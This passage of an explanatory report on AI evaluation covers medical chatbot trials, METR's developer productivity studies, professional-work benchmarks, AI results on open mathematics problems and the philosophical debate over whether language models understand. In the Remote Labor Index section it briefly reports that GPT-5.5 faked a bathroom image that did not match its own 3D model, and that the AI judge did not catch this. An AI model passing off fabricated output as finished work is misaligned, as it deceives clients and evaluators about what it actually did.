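|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | A little under half | About the same as people using a model |

People with a chatbot were no better than people without one at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming the condition. The odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high for people without a chatbot.

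The conversations help explain the gap between the models and their users. Many people described only some of the symptoms. The models usually suggested several conditions, and people often failed to pick out the relevant one. The models were also inconsistent, and gave opposite advice to two users who sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain.

The models had an easier task when tested alone, because they received the doctors' full text and didn't have to get the details by questioning a participant. The gap is also much smaller for the most important decision, which is what action to take. Even with the full text, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, about 12 points more often than their users. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe theirs better or worse.

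All three models date from 2024. A current model may ask better follow-up questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, and that finding still applies. A company therefore has to test its chatbot with patients if it wants to claim the chatbot helps them.

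### Exam questions and patient records

An exam question such as the one about the thyroid operation contains little beyond the facts a doctor needs, while a patient's record has pages of notes and laboratory results, most of them irrelevant to the current problem. The most useful test may be one that nobody has ordered yet.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) tested models based on Llama 2 on the hospital records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four common abdominal conditions. The models diagnosed these patients significantly less accurately than doctors did, although models of that generation could already do well on medical licensing questions. They also often failed to follow treatment guidelines, and their diagnoses changed with the order in which they received the information. Thellmann and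 colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alaa and colleagues that concluded more generally that high benchmark scores don't predict real-world performance.

*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric appointments, compared 12 models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialized medical models, and the experts scored 37 points higher. The best models got higher ratings than the experts for the treatments they proposed (3.48 against 2.96) and for expressing empathy (2.16 against 1.22), but the experts scored higher on interviewing (4.25 against 3.72).

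That pattern fits Bean's trial, where the models also did much better once someone else had collected the facts. But the appointments were simulated, and Bean's team found that simulated patients can be misleading, so the gaps could be larger or smaller with real patients.

### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI in programming. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks, most of them expected to take an hour or two, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in model. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

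The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown and thought AI had sped them up by about 20% (Kwa, 2026). This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown result applies more narrowly, because these developers knew their projects very well and had less to gain from a tool that could read the code for them. Some also had little experience with such tools.

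METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part. By February 2026, METR had data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

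Both of the later intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. METR still thinks that the tools were probably saving time by then, but that the trial could no longer measure how much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

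Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. The whole list takes 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

Two other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It raised the estimated speedup from 6% to about 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions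 that favor a high number.

### What has replaced the trial

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can still compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same problem, making a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. A fixed task removes the temptation to hold back work. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the improvement between two models, not the total benefit of using one.

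Surveys give higher figures than the trials did. In a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, METR found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to be skeptical of the size of this effect, including that developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. More code speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers used to spend writing it, a standard economic model gives an overall increase in output of

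$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of the time spent on code, $U$ is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The weakest assumption behind this estimate is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Developers in METR's first trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the useful increase is 4.4 instead of 8, and $U$ falls to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

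Studies of whole companies find that much of the gain disappears before the software is finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. It found that the tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports the same pattern. Developers wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released did not rise as much.

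Suppose, for example, that a code change takes five hours to write and three to review. AI cuts the writing to one hour, but the code is harder to check, so the review now takes four. Writing is five times faster, but the total only falls from eight hours to five. If the team is short of reviewers rather than programmers, it can now release only three-quarters as many changes as before.

METR spent 11 weeks examining how AI affects research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it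 falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The 19% slowdown was probably right about those developers at the time, but it therefore no longer describes current tools. Most of the newer evidence points to a speedup in writing code and a smaller one in finished work, though there is no reliable figure for either.

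### Two ways to grade professional work

Trials are slow and expensive, so some evaluators give models the kind of work that clients and employers pay for and compare the results with a professional's. The two best-known measures have no answer key, because a good floor plan or sales report can take many forms.

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and most call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the index, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture,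 audio and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as equal to or better than the professional's.

GPT-5.2 scored very differently under these similar-sounding definitions of success. It matched or beat professionals on 74.9% of GDPval tasks, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). On the Remote Labor Index, it succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

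Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. A language model can produce a report almost directly, while a ring design requires it to operate 3D software and notice that a prong looks wrong. The projects are also large, and one bad part can make a client reject the whole project. The percentage of "professional work" that AI can do therefore depends mostly on which work the evaluators chose.

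Scores on the index have risen quickly:

| Best agent | Projects judged at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Anthropic published the last figure, along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, far too small to explain the rise. Better setups explain some of the rise. By the time of Fable 5, the evaluators were giving agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until the first had fixed it. The later models also had to be able to use these resources, so the effects of the setup and the model can't easily be separated.

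Evaluators tried to reduce the cost of the index by using an AI judge, but they still pay people because the judge was far too generous to newer models. They had adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, yet it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model, which is the kind of computer work that agents do poorly. The judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it is useful for tracking progress. The index's results also don't support using time horizons outside programming, since agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

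### Checking costs and bad failures

A client still has to check all the work of an agent that scores 41.3%, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose a project takes a professional 11.5 hours, checking the agent's version takes one hour, and the professional starts again from scratch if it isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first raises the average human time to 12.2 hours. At 41.3%, it lowers the average to about 7.8 hours, a saving of a third. A modest improvement in the success rate, or an easier way to check the work, can therefore make an agent worth using.

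A partial score can make a model's work look more useful than it is. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against detailed lists of requirements. In February 2026, a researcher there found that AI failed every job task he gave it. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer models in the title, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its author some time, but someone still has to work out what is missing and add it.

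A success rate doesn't measure how badly a model fails, which also matters. Perrett and colleagues took a task from a 2016 statistics competition, in which each team wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. They gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 twenty times. Three of the programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked human teams, though none matched the best teams. Two were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is considered large.

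Nobody would believe an estimate of that size, so a glance at the output would have caught the error. A program whose answer is wrong by a plausible amount is more dangerous. Perrett and colleagues conclude that models don't consistently perform at the level of human experts, which is fair for Codex 5.2 on this task. But the study covers only one task and a model from about a year ago, so it is weak evidence about current agents that test their own programs. The method is still worth copying, because twenty attempts at one job show how consistently a model does it, which one attempt at each of twenty jobs can't.

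### Solving problems nobody had solved

The main weakness of exam questions is that a model may have memorized the answers. Unsolved problems avoid this because no answer existed to memorize. In mathematics, the results are also easier to judge than professional work, because a proof checker can verify them.

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Under the hypothesis, all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long, written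 in the language of the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer, along with a 76,000-line version, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read 17 million lines, but mathematicians need only check that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement. This makes the result more certain than almost any benchmark score. In 2025, models failed at the Tower of Hanoi by making illegal moves after a few dozen steps. A checker that rejects each faulty step keeps such mistakes from adding up, so a model that is unreliable over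 hundreds of steps on its own may still produce a correct argument with millions.

Results across a whole list of problems are better evidence than one success, which could be a lucky fit between a problem and a model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early December, examined the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. It counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI is by far the most likely explanation for such a steep rise. The analysis also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by trying a huge number of cases. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth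 of AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.

These results show that AI systems, at least with an expert's guidance, can find long, correct and new arguments on problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine answers they have already seen, unless "recombine" is defined very broadly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems about black holes before release. It also says they put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. This differs from solving an open problem, because people already had the proof.

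### Failed attempts and human help

A solved problem is much weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. This works well in mathematics because the checker can reject the failed attempts with little effort. A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache gets one answer and has no checker. The same model could therefore prove a great theorem and still give bad medical advice.

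It is also hard to tell how much of the work a person did. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Their joint proof can't show what either would have managed alone. Claude may have needed only a few hints that any number theorist could have given, or Alpöge's choice of approach may have been the hardest part. Researchers could find out by giving the same model to other mathematicians, and also running it with no one guiding it, starting each time from what people knew before the proof. Bean's trial made this kind of comparison for medical advice and found that the model did better without its users. In mathematics, an expert user may well improve the result.

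Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail on. djbinder's count partly corrects for this, because its list is based on how often papers mention a problem, not on whether AI solved it. But the other 68 problems were not resolved in those six months, and the count doesn't show how many of them the models tried, or for how long. A company could fix this by publishing a list of open problems and a budget before it starts, then reporting every attempt, as TheoPhysEval did for calculations with known answers.

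## Arguments about whether language models understand

A proof checker can certify that a model's proof is correct, but not that the model understood it. Specialists disagree about whether a language model could understand anything. A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) report in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. The respondents may have differed in what they expected of the models, which evaluations can check, and in what they meant by "understand", which evaluations cannot settle.

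### Bender and Koller's argument

The best-known argument against understanding comes from Bender and Koller, who were writing when GPT-2 was a leading model. It has three premises:

1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out what it is connected to.

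If all three are true, a language model can't learn meaning, and more text won't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to achieve. "Open the window!" belongs with the intent of getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent, which listeners do by combining the conventional meaning of the words with what they know about the situation. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that a learner can't get even conventional meanings from text alone, because those also link language to the world, for instance by fixing when a sentence is true.

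They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that whoever writes English sentences means something by them. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

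### The Chinese Room

The octopus thought experiment derives from the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and the person uses the rules to write answers so good that the speakers assume someone inside knows the language. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

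The best-known objection, called the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorized the rulebook and left the room, the person would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* that if "real" understanding makes no difference to what a system does, people who use the system don't need to worry about it.

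Searle assumes the answers are perfect, so no test of the answers could count against his conclusion. But Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away, which a test can check.

Bender and Koller tried a small version of the test themselves. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, one continuation advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrongly argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. The larger versions of GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, could do short sums.

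Bender and Koller could reply that arithmetic needs only form, while the coconut example still requires more. But they had chosen arithmetic as an example of a task that requires connecting language to something outside it. If every task a model masters is reclassified as needing only form, the argument no longer predicts any particular failure.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the skeptical view its most famous name in their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without regard to what they mean. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as sampling does. Bender and Alex Hanna still hold, in a 2025 book quoted by Lupyan, that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent".

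Lupyan argues that the label insults the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week, because they can surely tell competent language from parroting. Popularity is weak evidence, though, since people also believed that Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, understood them, a tendency Mitchell and Krakauer describe as the Eliza effect. Lupyan argues more persuasively that competence doesn't require being able to draw a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. Critics had faulted models for failing at this task, but Lupyan's five-year-old can't do it either and uses language very well.

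Keller and Eisenmann argue against the idea that a system trained merely to predict the next word can't be doing anything sophisticated. They point out that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. This shows that a simple objective can lead to complex processing, but not that it did so in language models. Findings such as the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT are better evidence of that, because researchers found a structure that the training objective didn't specify.

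A new proof of a famous conjecture is not parroting in the everyday sense of repeating what one has heard. But Bender and Hanna's claim also concerns intent, so they could accept that a model produced a new and correct proof and still deny that the model meant anything by it.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning does not depend on a link to objects in the world. People understand many expressions that refer to nothing. For example, San Francisco has no king, but people can still work out which neighborhood he would live in. Even for "postage stamp", the physical object matters less than how it is used. A stamp could be a barcode, a radio chip or, among intelligent ants, a smell, as long as someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

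Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, much as force, mass and acceleration get their meaning partly from the equation $f = ma$. On this view, a model that relates stamps correctly to payment, letters and delivery has part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as another part of meaning, which matters for some concepts and not for others. "Water", for example, already meant something before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and the discovery made the concept richer.

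Bender and Koller have a good answer to this: someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can follow definitions from word to word forever without learning what any word refers to. Relations among concepts may be enough to give "justice" its meaning because people have already connected many related words to their experience.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further than Piantadosi and Hill. He follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this definition, a model of language only has to master the relations within text. Borchmann adds that nobody demands that a calculator understand "1+2" before using it. This is a good reason to use a calculator, but not to think that it understands. Mańczak also accepted that a few words can't get their meaning from other words, since definitions would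 otherwise be circular. Bender and Koller were asking how a model trained on text could learn those few words.

Piantadosi and Hill also address intent, arguing that a model's sentences express something because they come from internal states with conceptual roles. They thought it probable that large models plan ahead to some extent, and later evidence supports this. Keller and Eisenmann describe circuit-tracing results in which a model writing a poem represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the line. But planning a rhyme falls far short of intent in Bender and Koller's sense, which is wanting to tell a reader something.

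### What text reveals about the world

Another reply accepts that meaning involves the world but holds that text contains enough information about it. Suppose someone has read that Ashby is 10 km from Barton, Barton is 20 km from Corley, and Ashby is 25 km from Corley. This reader then finds a map with three unlabeled dots at those distances from each other. Only one way of labeling the dots fits, so the reader can tell which dot is Barton although nobody has pointed to it. If all three towns were 20 km apart, all six ways of labeling the dots would fit, and the reader could not tell which dot was which town.

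Words may be more like the first set of towns. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of human color perception, such as which colors are similar. Given a few examples that paired words with actual colors, large models could match the rest. The models still needed those examples, so this doesn't fully refute Bender and Koller, but it suggests that text provides most of what a learner needs.

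Piantadosi and Hill offer an analogy from biology. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, had no zinc ions in its training data. Yet for proteins that hold one, it often arranges the surrounding parts correctly, leaving a gap where the zinc belongs. The zinc had influenced the shapes of the proteins in the training data, much as the world influences what people write.

Bender and Koller could reply that the reader needed a map with dots to label, and that a model that has only received text has nothing equivalent. It can't pick out a coconut, however well it knows how the word relates to other words. That is true of the octopus when it cuts the cable, but it might not stay true if someone gave the octopus a camera. Bender and Koller consider a similar case, a model trained on English text and a separate set of photos, with no information about which words go with which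 photos. They argue that it couldn't answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Their conclusion isn't obvious because, as with the towns, whether the model could answer depends on how distinctive the structure of the two collections is, which researchers can measure.

The octopus story also combines several questions. To improve the catapult, the octopus would need to know what individual words refer to, what A wants, and some engineering. Many fluent English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult, yet they understand English. Another question is whether understanding requires conscious awareness. Bender and Koller write that language learning relies on being aware of what another person is attending to. "Aware" could mean having a conscious experience or merely keeping track of the other person's attention, which a system might do without conscious experience.

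### Several kinds of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson object to Bender and Koller's standard for understanding. They accuse them of the "singleton fallacy", treating understanding as one thing when the word covers many loosely related abilities. For example, someone carrying a heavy box toward a door calls out "Door!" One listener can use the word correctly in a sentence. Another can point to the door. A third realizes the person needs help and opens the door. A fourth misunderstands the request but helps by offering to take the box. It would be odd to say that only one of them understands "door".

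They argue that defining understanding as the recovery of intent has an awkward consequence. A scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables sorts each reply into one of a few intents, such as accepting or refusing a time. By Bender and Koller's definition, it might understand more than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot recovers only the few intents its programmers listed and would fail if someone meant anything else. This seems right, but understanding would then depend on the range of intents a system can handle, and a general-purpose model would do much better than the chatbot.

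Sahlgren and Carlsson also change the bear test. In their version, the octopus has spent 20 years reading everything that passes through a transatlantic internet cable, rather than just two people's chats. They doubt that it would still have nothing to say about bears and sticks. It couldn't recognize a bear, and they agree that no text-only model can act on an instruction in the physical world, but it could give advice.

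Bender and Koller had anticipated the objection that more text would help. They argued that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorize. A model can also generalize from the pairs in its training data, and how far it does so has to be tested.

### Training on more than text

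The argument's most outdated premise is that language models train only on form. Many now also learn from images, people's preferences and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller never claimed that their argument covered such systems. They wrote that a model could conceivably learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. One of their examples is now a reason not to apply the argument to current products. They imagined a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub without seeing what any program does, and argued that it couldn't learn to run one. A model whose programs have been run and graded millions of times has received the kind of information they said was missing.

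Skeptics could still argue that the extra information is limited. A rating shows which of two answers a person preferred but not what the person was trying to find out, and a passing test shows what a program does but not what "rope" refers to. So the argument has changed from what is possible in principle to how much each source of training contributes. Researchers could investigate that by training otherwise identical models with and without images, then comparing them on words for visible things and words for abstract ones.

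### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behavior alone can't establish intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in a conversation of limited length. A machine that looked up these replies would pass any test of that length, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. The same argument applies to any finite test, since a lookup table could contain all the right answers.

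This is a claim about what intelligence is, so it requires only that such a machine be possible, and the machine's enormous size is no objection. But size matters a great deal to whether a real system could be such a machine. At Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character, 500 characters of English, or about a hundred words, have about $2^{0.6 \times 500} = 2^{300}$ likely versions, which is roughly $10^{90}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so a judge who types only a hundred words could defeat any table that anyone could build.

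A table for a published benchmark, by contrast, is easy to build. The answers to GSM8K's 1,000 test problems would fit in a small file, and a model whose training data included them may have memorized some. Block's argument is therefore a serious practical concern for fixed, public tests, but a much weaker one for questions written after a model's training ended. It does not apply when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

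A model that doesn't store every answer in a table may still use shortcuts. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$ and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who identifies understanding with test scores will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who cares about how a system works inside will prefer EQUATION.

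New questions help to distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 11.0 meters. But a slightly better version of LOOK-UP could average its entries for one and two seconds (4.9 and 19.6 meters if air resistance is negligible) and answer 12.3, which is close enough to pass a lenient test. Averaging fails badly for a time far outside the table, or for an object falling on the Moon. The further a new question is from anything a system has encountered, the fewer shortcuts can explain a correct answer. Current models' success on unpublished physics problems is therefore much stronger evidence of a general ability than a higher score on familiar questions would be.

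### Accounts of understanding and their evidence

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of machine understanding by how they define understanding. Ability-based accounts define it by what a system can do. Model-based accounts define it as having the right internal representations or procedures, so performance is only indirect evidence of it. Either type can add requirements about the system's history, such as contact with the thing it understands, or about its subjective experience. Bender and Koller require both contact with the world and the social ability to recover what people intend.

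| Understanding requires | Results that count for it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A broad ability | Success on new problems and altered versions of old ones | Failure once a shortcut is gone, if nothing else about the task got harder |
| An internal model | Editing the model's internal state changes its answers as predicted | Correct answers that turn out to depend on surface cues |
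| Contact with the world | Picking out a described object in new photos, or carrying out an instruction | Fluent text about objects that the system can't identify |
| Grasp of people's intentions | Responding well to an indirect request in an unfamiliar situation | The same response when the speaker's knowledge or purpose changes |
| Conscious experience | No accepted test | No accepted test |

The same result can be evidence of understanding on one account but not on another. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which a simple classifier used the middle layers of Llama 3 8B to tell whether a statement was true, with 94% accuracy. They conclude that when a model gives a false answer, it has sometimes represented the truth internally. On a model-based account, such a model could have some understanding, but on an ability-based account its wrong answer would count against it. Chen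 and colleagues argue that few people would say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if that person regularly misapplied it, even if a scan found the law encoded in the person's brain. Many model-based accounts therefore also require that the representation control what the system does.

Psychologists' tests of whether children can track other people's beliefs bear on the social account. In one, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written problems of a similar kind as six-year-olds do. In another study, by Tomer Ullman, GPT-3.5 passed the original bag problem but often failed when the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. When later researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see,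 many of the errors disappeared. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble understanding the physical world than understanding people's beliefs. These models are old, but the follow-up shows how to find out which kind of understanding is missing.

Mitchell and Krakauer hold a demanding version of the model-based account. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts organized into compact causal models, which people can build from little data and use to work out what would happen if something were different. In 2023 they listed abilities that AI systems lacked, including intervening on the world to test hypotheses. AI systems can now do this at least in machine learning research, where Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than the experts it was compared with. Language models still need far more data than people do, and train on trillions of tokens. Mitchell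 and Krakauer leave open whether AI systems have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that networks often understand in the model-based sense, meaning that they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable predictions. It also argues that this understanding falls short of the scientific ideal because it unifies little and doesn't explicitly reduce a subject to simpler principles. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured", which suggests something whole has broken, because they think partial mechanisms can work well together.

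### Disputes about the word and disputes about facts

Asking whether the two sides expect different test results helps show what a dispute is about. Piantadosi and Hill agree with Bender and Koller that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. They disagree about whether the rest of what it knows should be called meaning, and no experiment will decide that. Nor will an experiment settle the dispute between Searle and the defenders of the systems reply, because both sides imagine the same room giving the same answers.

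Bender and Koller predict that a text-only system will give itself away. Lupyan cites a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, meaning that people who chatted with them couldn't reliably tell them from humans. This result counts against the prediction, but it isn't a clean test because chatbots have had training beyond text prediction. A cleaner test would ask a base model trained on text alone about devices invented after its training ended, and compare its answers with those of people who had never seen the devices either.

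Even a clear result might not end the argument, because a dispute about facts can become a dispute about what words mean. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they also suggest that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but anyone who makes this argument should say in advance which tasks do require understanding.

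Queloz and Beckmann argue that it matters whether we say a model "understands". Their example is a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. The model's 95% score on a medical benchmark isn't enough to decide, because the model may have relied on shortcuts. Its record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. The doctor therefore has to ask whether the model has picked up on how the disease works or only on how people write about it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is the same as asking whether the model understands.

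They are right that past scores can't settle the question for an unusual patient. The doctor also can't trace the model's circuits during an appointment, but can still learn something useful without a theory of understanding. If the model diagnosed preeclampsia, which involves high blood pressure, the doctor can change the blood pressure reading to normal and ask again. If the model gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence, it has probably missed how the disease works.
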